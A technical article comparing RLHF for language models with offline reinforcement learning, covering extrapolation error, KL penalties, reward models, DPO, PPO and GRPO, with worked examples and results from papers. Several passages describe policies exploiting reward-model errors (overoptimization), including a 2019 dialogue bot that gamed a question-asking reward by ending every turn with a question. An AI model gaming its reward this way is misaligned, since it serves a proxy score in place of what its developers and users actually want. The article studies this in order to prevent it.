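# Where RLHF for language models departs from offline reinforcement learning

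## Offline reinforcement learning and RLHF side by side

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. ChatGPT made the method widely known, and it is now one of several training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

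Offline reinforcement learning developed separately from RLHF, in fields such as robotics, medicine and recommendation systems, where letting a half-trained program act is costly or dangerous. It learns how to act from a fixed log of past behavior, with no further interaction. In outline, the two methods are similar. Both start from an existing record, fit a function that estimates how good a choice is, and keep the trained policy close to existing behavior. If these similarities are more than superficial, the known failures and tested remedies of offline reinforcement learning should carry over to language models; otherwise, the remedies may address a problem that RLHF does not have.

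### Learning from a fixed log

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

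Offline reinforcement learning differs from other reinforcement learning in where its data comes from. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) contrast it with two older arrangements in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts and is updated with the experience it has just collected. In the classic off-policy arrangement, the policy still collects new experience, but training also reuses experience from its earlier versions. An offline learner has only a static dataset, collected before training by another policy, called the behavior policy, which may be unknown. One of the tutorial's examples is hospital treatment histories, in which the physicians' choices are the logged actions. No hospital would let a partly trained policy prescribe treatments to collect more data.

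The definition of offline reinforcement learning has not changed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still describes a static dataset collected by one or more behavior policies, which may be unknown. It names limited coverage as a basic difficulty, because the data may not include what the new policy would do. Where several policies contributed to a log, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines the behavior policy as the distribution of actions in each state of the dataset, so every log has a behavior policy.

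Replaying a log cannot show how well a new policy would do, because the new policy will at some point leave the recorded path. Many offline methods therefore learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and keeps to the policy afterwards. They learn it by bootstrapping, which means estimating a state's value from the estimated value of the next. For a logged step from $s$ to $s'$ the training target is

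$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the new policy would choose in $s'$. The reward and the next state come from the log. The action $\pi(s')$ need not, and this is where the trouble starts.

Suppose the behavior policy always took the same action in state B, and that action is worth 1. Another available action is worth 0, but it never appears in the log, so the network's estimate for it is whatever the weights happen to give, say 5. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate now picks the unlogged one. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward on the way to B, the backup (the update that carries value from a state to the one before it) gives the previous state, A, a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The state before A then gets 4.05 instead of 0.81. If A also offered a well-documented action worth 2, the policy would pass it up and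 go to B, where it would receive 0. An agent that could still act would try the unlogged action in B, receive 0 and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, and its log contains no data on that action to correct the estimate.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error. Estimates for unseen actions can be too high or too low, but a policy that maximizes over them selects those that are too high. The main cause of the error is that actions are missing from the log. The log also holds only a finite sample of where each action leads, and the training loss gives most weight to situations the behavior policy met often, which may differ from those the new policy will meet.

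The tests used a simulated hopping robot. In the most informative one, two agents used the same algorithm and trained simultaneously on the same experience, which only one of them generated. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. Training on an expert's log did not help either, because the agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated.

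Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on another simulated robot in which performance first rises and then collapses as training continues. Larger logs do not generally prevent the collapse, so ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation. The problem is not limited to robots with continuous controls. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing offline algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single behavior policy, and found that they did worse than both a standard online learner and the behavior policy itself.

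### Staying near the behavior policy

The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to what the log covers. In the example, a backup restricted to logged actions would use 1 instead of 5 and pass back the correct value of 0.9. Fujimoto and colleagues built a similar rule into an algorithm called BCQ. A generative model proposes actions like those in the log, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value.

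A softer approach, behavior regularization, lets the policy depart from the behavior policy $\pi_b$ but charges it for doing so. In the general form that Wu and colleagues give, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\alpha$ sets the price. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of $\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi_b(a\mid s)$ over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero when the policies agree and grows large when the new policy favors actions that the behavior policy hardly ever took. Designers can also put the penalty into the bootstrapped targets, which steers the policy away from states that would lead to larger departures later. Wu and colleagues compared such variants on four simulated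 robots and found that much of the elaborate machinery in earlier methods was unnecessary. A fixed $\alpha$ even had a modest edge over one that the algorithm adjusted as it went.

Levine and colleagues point out that if the behavior policy is poor, a policy close to it may be much worse than the best one the data would support. They also doubt that KL divergence is the right measure of closeness. If the behavior policy acted at random, every action would be in the log and there would be little to guard against, yet a KL penalty would still push the new policy toward randomness. They argue that a better constraint would rule out actions outside the data and let the policy concentrate on the best of those inside it. Computing the penalty also usually requires estimating $\pi_b$ by training a copy of it on the log. RLHF developers can skip this step because they have the reference model and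 can compute its probabilities exactly.

### How RLHF trains a language model

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to answer questions by imitating example answers. In the second, developers collect preference data by obtaining two responses to a prompt $x$ and having a person mark one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). They then train a reward model on these choices and, in the third step, optimize the language model against it. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

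The standard reward model is a language model with an added output that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, $r(x,y)$. It learns from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the labelled pairs:

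$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The absolute level of the scores is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The loss also does not directly constrain the scores of responses outside the labelled pairs. Those scores depend on how the model generalizes, much as the network's estimate for the unlogged action in state B did.

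In the final step the language model $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from the first step. The current model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty takes away $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23 points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model nearer home.

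Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. The objective above has a known exact solution, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference model. This makes the policy an implicit reward model, and DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to it directly. In its basic form, DPO trains only on the stored pairs and samples no new text.

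### The counterparts, and who matched them

Set beside each other, the two methods pair off as follows.

| Role | Offline reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor for the trained policy | Behavior policy | Reference model |
| Item in the dataset | Logged action | Labelled response |
| Learned estimate of quality | Value function | Reward model |
| Charge for leaving the anchor | Behavior regularization | KL penalty |

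The last row is the closest match, because the two formulas have the same form once $r$ replaces $Q$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ replaces $\pi_b$ and $\beta$ replaces $\alpha$. The match between value function and reward model is looser. A reward model scores a finished response and is trained on recorded choices, whereas a value function predicts the reward still to come under a particular policy, and its targets, as Lambert notes, change when the policy does.

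Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues combined offline reinforcement learning with RLHF in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), when RLHF for language models was still new. They put over 40 dialogue models on a website, let people chat with them for several months, and logged 14,232 pairs of user input and model response. They then computed rewards from the log, based on signals such as how cheerful the user's replies were, how long the conversation lasted and how often the user typed "ha". They trained new models on the log alone, treating each word of a response as an action chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. A KL penalty kept the policy close to a pretrained language model. To their knowledge, they were the first to use KL control this way to learn from a fixed log.

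Without the penalty, the bot exploited the rewards. One of them was for asking questions, so it asked one every turn and kept going to the 30-token limit, in phrases like "where did you say to me?". Human raters scored the bots on five qualities, each on a 7-point scale. The unpenalized bot averaged 11.9 in total, and the penalized ones between 14.0 and 14.7. The penalized bots improved on other offline methods, but their quality ratings were no better than those of the pretrained model they started from, though users reacted to them more warmly. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that captured only part of what makes a good conversation.

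This was offline reinforcement learning in the full sense, with bootstrapped values and with rewards computed from people's recorded replies rather than by an RLHF-style reward model. The log came from some 40 models of different designs, but the penalty measured distance from a single pretrained model or, in one variant, from a weighted average of several, so even here the anchor was not quite the behavior policy. The averaged anchor scored 14.4 and the comparable single one 14.7, each with a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so the results don't show whether the choice matters. Wu and colleagues and Levine and colleagues both later classified the method as regularization toward the behavior policy, which overlooks the difference.

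Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, concluded that RLHF only partly resembles offline reinforcement learning. Ideally a person would judge every response as the model trains, but that costs too much, so developers collect labels once and learn from the stored set, as in offline learning. Unlike in an offline problem, however, the environment's dynamics are known, because the next state is the existing text plus one more token. Developers can therefore generate as many new responses as they like and score them with the reward model. Sun classes this as online inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behavior and then optimizes a policy against it by trial and error.

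Sun is right about the transitions. Chen and colleagues describe a setting distinct from both online and offline learning, in which a simulator returns the outcome of any action in any state. Language generation fits that description as far as the next state is concerned. This does not remove the offline difficulty, because knowing which text comes next does not show what people would think of it, and the reward model's information about that still comes entirely from the stored labels.

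### Three data regimes

Part of the confusion comes from the word "online". Sun uses it both for a process in which people judge each new response and for optimization against a reward model trained on old judgments. Because this distinction matters, this section uses three names instead.

- *Fixed data only*: training uses the stored responses and their labels. Plain DPO belongs here, as does offline reinforcement learning proper.
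- *New samples, old labels*: the current policy writes new responses, and a reward model trained on existing preferences scores them. This is the standard RLHF recipe.
- *New labels*: people, or a stand-in for them, judge responses from the current policy during training.

Writers call both of the last two "online", but only new labels add information about preferences. In the worked example, using new samples with old labels would be like letting the agent travel to B and take the unlogged action. It would then receive a reward of 5, rather than the 0 it would get with new labels, because the network that produced the bad estimate also computes the reward.

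### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

When a policy exploits these errors, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization, and the KL penalty in RLHF is mainly there to prevent it. The question-asking bot is an early example of a similar problem, though its reward was a hand-written rule rather than a learned model.

To observe overoptimization, researchers need some measure of true quality, and paying people to rate thousands of responses at every stage of training is expensive. Many experiments therefore replace the people with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. Researchers use it to label pairs of responses, then train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They optimize a policy against the proxy and use the gold model to score the policy's responses along the way.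 Overoptimization appears when the proxy score keeps rising but the gold score does not.

The design lets researchers generate as many consistent labels as they want and vary one factor at a time. But the gold model is also a network with gaps in its training data. If the proxy has the same gaps, a policy can exploit both models, and the experiment will not reveal a failure that people would notice. Human labellers also disagree with one another and change their minds, while a gold model's labels stay consistent unless the researchers add noise.

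### Where the counterparts may fail

The table's pairings could fail at four points. One is what counts as an action. In the example, extrapolation error caused harm by spreading from state to state, but if a whole response is a single action, there is no next state for it to spread to. Treating each token as an action restores the multiple steps and raises the question of whether their values have to be learned by bootstrapping.

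Offline RL and RLHF also differ in who produced the data. In offline RL, the behavior policy generated the logged data by definition, but in RLHF the reference model may have written none of the responses that people labelled. In that case, a penalty for moving away from the reference model would keep the policy near text on which the reward model has little data.

Another difference is that offline reinforcement learning allows no new data, while RLHF nearly always samples new responses and sometimes collects new labels. The comparison may therefore hold for some RLHF setups but not others, depending on what new data they use.

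In offline reinforcement learning, a value function can be badly wrong about actions missing from the logged data, partly because it trains on its own estimates. An RLHF reward model trains on recorded human choices and starts from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, so it may extrapolate better to responses it has not seen. Tests on unfamiliar responses can measure how much better.

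## What theory says when a whole response is the action

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the people who label preference data judge the response as a whole. Researchers can treat either each token or the whole response as the action. The choice affects whether an error can spread from state to state, as it did in the example of states A and B.

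### Two descriptions of a single reply

At token level, RLHF is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward model scores only finished responses. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes how common software for PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the default algorithm for the final step of RLHF, assigns this score to tokens. The last token receives the whole score, the others receive zero, and each token's share of the KL penalty is subtracted from its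 reward.

At the sequence level, the same task is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one option (the complete response), and receives a reward for it, which ends the episode. This description is older than large language models. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers who trained translation systems on user feedback already treated a full translated sentence as one action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) connects preference labels with a variant called the dueling bandit, in which the learner tries two options and observes only which one a person prefers.

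For a single reply the two descriptions define the same problem. Appending a token always has the same known result, so a state contains nothing except the prompt and the actions already taken. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, draw the consequence that the sequence of actions can stand in for the states, and that the whole sequence can count as a single "arm" of a bandit. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the response:

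$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The KL penalty is also the same whether it is computed per token or for the whole response, because the logarithm of this product is a sum over tokens. If training makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the response becomes about 13,800 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.95 points of reward either way. The rewards match as long as the discount factor is 1, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) gives as the usual setting in RLHF. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-token response would keep only 37% of its score, and a shorter one would keep more.

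Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe an "interesting contradiction" in standard RLHF, where the reward is for the whole response, as in a bandit problem, but PPO estimates values and makes updates token by token. The two formulations differ in method but have the same best policy, and working at token level is a way to find out which parts of a response earned its score. Rafailov and colleagues showed this by taking DPO, which its inventors derived as a bandit method, and rederiving it at token level, where each token gets a reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Then they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one, and computed these rewards with a DPO-trained model. The rewards changed at the false details and stayed about the same for most other tokens, although the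 model's training data ranked only whole summaries. They present this as qualitative evidence and call for larger tests.

### What known transitions remove

Sun argues that RLHF avoids much of the difficulty of offline learning because its transitions are known. The argument rests on a result about imitation learning. A policy that learns to copy an expert's log is trained only on the states in that log. When it makes a mistake in use, it reaches a state that the log may not contain, where another mistake is more likely. If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on logged states, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\varepsilon$. If it can instead train on the states that its own choices lead to, the bound grows as $T\varepsilon$. For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, these expressions give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes.

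A language model can visit those states without risk and with little compute, because the state is just the text it has written. A hospital policy cannot do the same, because nobody knows how a patient would have responded to a treatment that is not in the log.

As Sun mentions, the better bound also requires an expert to supply the correct action in every state the learner visits. RLHF has no such expert. It has a reward model, which scores the finished response instead of supplying the correct token, so the theorem does not directly apply to RLHF.

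Not all preference methods use this opportunity. According to the survey, the main appeal of the bandit description is that the learner need not explore the environment's dynamics, which allows simpler methods such as DPO. But plain DPO samples no new text, so it gives up the benefit that Sun describes.

### Where errors enter

In offline reinforcement learning, errors spread through the bootstrapped values of actions missing from the logged data. PPO also trains a value network, which predicts a response's final score from the prompt and the text so far. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that lead to better results than predicted. But this network learns from text just generated by the current policy or a very recent version of it, and the reward model scores each finished response. If the network predicts 5 for an opening whose continuations all score 0, the next batch of samples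 will include those zeros and pull the prediction down, whereas an offline learner can't collect new samples to correct such an error.

Some bootstrapping remains because the usual estimator mixes the final score with the network's predictions for later tokens. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting bias in the advantage, the amount by which a token did better than predicted. With a discount of 1, the bound is at most twice the network's largest error, however long the response.

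Other algorithms omit the value network. RLOO and GRPO sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each score with the group's average. REBEL samples two responses and trains the policy so that the difference in their log-probability ratios matches the difference in their rewards. It matched or outperformed PPO on summarization and general chat. Gao and colleagues, who developed REBEL, argue that PPO's value network made sense for robot control, where networks are randomly initialized and the dynamics are unpredictable, but that neither condition applies to fine-tuning a language model. An algorithm can therefore treat tokens as actions without learning their values by bootstrapping.

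Extrapolation error therefore enters mainly through the reward model. To apply the earlier example here, let A be a prompt and B the same prompt plus a first token. Of the three possible complete responses, one starts with a different token and is worth 2, and the other two pass through B and are worth 1 and 0. The reward model scores the responses worth 2 and 1 correctly but gives the one worth 0 a score of 5.

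The optimal policy under the KL penalty has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that writes each response a third of the time, training raises the probability of the worthless response to 94%, whereas correct scores would have lowered it to 9%. The average true worth of the policy's responses falls from 1 to 0.11, whereas correct scores would have raised it to 1.58. For this one prompt, the outcome is as bad as in the offline version, and the policy again favors the worthless response over the one worth 2.

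The error affects the score of only one response, and the other two keep their correct scores of 2 and 1. At token level, the inflated score also raises the values of A and B, but these are just the opening stretches of the same response. A robot can reach the same posture by many routes, so an inflated value for that posture passes back along all of them. By contrast, a text state contains its whole history, so it has exactly one predecessor. The error of 5 therefore cannot reach the value of any other prompt through a backup, and it cannot compound through a chain of estimates.

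Error can also spread from one prompt to another. A reward model is a neural network, so if it overrates a response to one prompt, it will probably overrate similar responses to other prompts, for instance by favoring length or flattery. Any learned predictor has this kind of generalization error. Its size depends on the reward model and its data, and can't be determined from the structure of the decision problem.

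### Almost every response is new

A common first idea from offline reinforcement learning is to distrust the estimates for actions that are missing from the log. In a game with a few buttons this makes sense, because the log either contains a button press in a given situation or doesn't. With whole responses as actions, the test loses its use. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 positions give

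$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

possible responses. A preference dataset with a million of them would contain about one in $10^{464}$. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but allowing only ten sensible tokens at each position still leaves $10^{100}$.

Nearly every response that a policy samples is therefore absent from the data, including harmless rewordings of labelled answers, bizarre strings that happen to score highly, and fresh samples from the reference model. A policy restricted to labelled responses could only recite them. Since almost all responses are unseen, knowing that a response is unseen doesn't help separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. Robots with continuous controls never repeat an action exactly either, but a robot's action is a short list of numbers, so an engineer can measure how close a new action is to those in the log. Closeness in wording is a less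 reliable guide for text, because two responses can differ only by the word "not" and deserve opposite scores.

Zhong and colleagues use the same count to argue for rewards on individual tokens. With $A$ tokens and $H$ positions, a learner that receives only one score per response may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. If it receives a score for every token, and some response has probability at least $A^{-\xi}$ under an ideal policy, $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries are enough. In their example, with two tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, this cuts eight tries to four. The result assumes that a score for one response gives no information about any other. Reward models exist because that assumption is false, so the count shows how much generalization has to reduce the search and doesn't estimate how much training is needed.

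The token-level description also suggests a way to handle unseen responses. A response can be new as a whole even though every token in it is a normal continuation of the text before it. Support can therefore be defined token by token, by whether the data-generating policies would plausibly have written each token in its context. The RLHF algorithm BSPO separates supported from unsupported text this way. Since the preceding text is usually new too, this requires a model that estimates token probabilities in contexts absent from the dataset, so the approach still depends on generalization. It may also miss faults in the response as a whole, such as a page of perfectly normal sentences that repeat each other.

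*DPO Meets PPO* makes coverage at this level precise. Zhong and colleagues assume that each token's reward is a linear function of known features of the token and its context. They fit the reward to preference pairs and subtract a penalty where the labelled pairs provide little information about those features, which is a standard precaution in offline reinforcement learning. Their bound on the policy's shortfall depends on how well the pairs cover the features of the token choices that the best policy would make, so a response need not appear in the data if its features do. The bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs.

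The theoretical result depends mostly on the assumption that the features are known, and the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues trained drops the penalty. It takes token rewards from a DPO model and optimizes them with PPO. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, it won 27.0% of comparisons, against 19.5% for standard PPO. This is good evidence that spreading the reward over the tokens helps PPO learn, but it doesn't test whether token-level coverage predicts where a reward model goes wrong.

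### Is it still reinforcement learning?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a reply is a single action with a single reward, reinforcement learning contributes little beyond a form of supervised fine-tuning. The paper critiques GRPO as DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, where a program checks the final answer to a problem and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

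They object to two assumptions in the way researchers set up the problem. The states are only sequences of past actions, and the training algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens instead of working out what each one contributed. From there they simplify GRPO step by step. They drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that other work found it to have little effect. They assume that the policy has changed too little since it wrote the samples for GRPO's limit on large updates to apply. What remains of the objective is

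$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \frac{\pi(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right], \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses sampled for a question, $|y_i|$ is the length of a response and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote it. With rewards of 1 and 0, $\hat{A}_i$ takes only two values per question. If two of five responses are correct, it is 1.22 for those two and −0.82 for the rest. The update raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, and in their own version they give both groups a fixed, equal weight.

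They compared the methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown) and, for models trained on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500). The table shows some of their results as percentages of problems solved.

| Model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct and incorrect responses | Fine-tuning on correct responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
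| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

"Comparable" is a fair description of the results on GSM8K, where the scores are close, including for two larger models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It overstates the similarity on the other benchmarks. GRPO leads by more than 5 points on Countdown with the 1.5B model and trails by 15 on MATH-500, where it scored below the untrained Llama model's 40.8.

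The name is also debatable. The version whose results keep up with GRPO's trains on samples from the current policy, lowers the probability of wrong answers and retains GRPO's corrections for stale samples. Few people would call that supervised fine-tuning, and "a simple policy-gradient method" would describe it just as well. Fine-tuning on correct responses alone is closer to what supervised fine-tuning usually means, but its results on Countdown were uneven. It scored 18 points below GRPO with the 1.5B model and 6 points above it with the 0.5B model.

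The critique is right that a single reply in RLHF is a bandit problem, which needs only deterministic transitions and one final reward. But assigning equal credit to every token is a design choice in GRPO, not a feature of the task, since Rafailov and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues assign uneven credit in the same setting. The claimed equivalence also depends on a checker that returns 1 or 0. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so responses no longer fall into two groups with one weight each. The simplification also removes the KL penalty, the part of RLHF that most resembles offline reinforcement learning. The penalty is there to limit the damage from a learned reward model's wrong scores, and there is little need for it when the checker is reliable.

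Token-level credit still matters under the bandit description, as another finding in the same study shows. GRPO divides each response's credit by its length, so in the example above the penalty per token is 0.0082 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only 0.0020 for one of 400. In training on Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer while correct ones lengthened only slightly. Samineni and colleagues conclude that this division accounts for much of the increase in response length, which DeepSeek took as a sign of better reasoning.

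### Conversations and tools

Everything so far concerns one prompt and one reply. In a conversation, the user replies to the model's response, and a model that uses tools gets back a web page or an error report. The next state then contains the old text, the model's own words, and this new input. Hu and colleagues note that with several turns, transitions at token level are no longer deterministic, and the contextual bandit at sequence level becomes a full Markov decision process with one action per turn.

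Some of the convenient mathematics then fails. At token level, the total reward of an exchange splits into parts, as a formula from Zhong and colleagues shows when rearranged:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_1) + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best value obtainable from state $s$, after the KL penalty, and $s'$ is the random next state. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the next states turned out than expected. It is zero when transitions are deterministic. DPO uses only the first sum, since $V^*(s_1)$ cancels when two responses share a prompt. The luck term does not cancel, so if people prefer one conversation because the user in it happened to ask an easy follow-up question, DPO will attribute the preference to the model's words. Rafailov and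 colleagues suggest extending DPO to conversations and to agents that browse the web, but their derivation assumes deterministic transitions, so its guarantee does not cover those settings.

Errors can again spread from B back to A, where A is now the user's first question and B is the point after the user's second message. The value of the first reply depends on what can happen from B onwards, which a training method has to estimate. An overestimate of 5 at B raises the estimated value of every first reply that tends to lead there. If the only data is a log of past conversations, the learner can't correct the error, because no user ever answered the replies that the new policy would have given. The 2019 chatbot study had only such a log, with rewards taken from users' recorded reactions, so it had to treat the problem as offline reinforcement learning.

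How much of the offline difficulty comes back depends on whether a program or a person supplies the next state. Developers can run a program in a test environment as often as they like, so they can sample its transitions even though they don't know them in advance. Hu and colleagues trained agents in this setting on two tool-use benchmarks. Their method updates the last turn first and works backwards, so that each earlier turn trains against later turns that have already improved. They report relative gains of 24% to 55% over existing algorithms and fewer training collapses. They also find that PPO keeps its theoretical guarantees over several turns only if its value network is perfect, and that an accurate value network is harder to get for several turns than for a single reply. People can't be rerun, but developers can pay them to talk to each new version of the model, or train another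 model to imitate them, which adds a learned transition with its own errors. Developers who do neither have only the logged conversations.

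## What theory says when the reference model did not write the data

The reference model may not have generated any of the labelled responses, so it is a different kind of anchor from the behavior policy in offline reinforcement learning.

### Three distributions

RLHF involves three distributions over responses. The data-generating policies, written $\mu$ here, produce the responses that people compare, and so determine where the reward model has training data. The policy in training, $\pi$, produces the responses that the reward model has to score. The KL penalty discourages $\pi$ from moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

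When $\mu$ and the anchor are the same policy, a response with a small penalty is also well represented in the data. When they differ, a response can have a small penalty but no labels, or a large penalty despite having many labels. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) state in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that KL regularization acts as behavior regularization if the reference policy also generated the data, but otherwise does not directly tie the learned policy to the behavior policy.

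The prompts used to train the policy can also differ from those used to collect labels, even if the reference model wrote every labelled response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes these two sets of prompts and splits coverage into a prompt part and a policy part.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. If that is its purpose, the penalty should be high where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Whether distance from the reference model is large in those places depends on $\mu$.

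### The best policy under the penalty

A short calculation confirms the form of the optimal policy used in the last section. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

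Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities inside the logarithms and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, as the proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also shows. DPO relies on the equation for $r(y)$.

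The data-generating policies appear nowhere in the solution. They can affect the policy only through $r$, by making the reward model accurate for some responses and not for others. The size of that effect follows from the odds between two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}.$$

Overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, whether the error comes from too few labels or something else. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of half a point multiplies the odds by 148.

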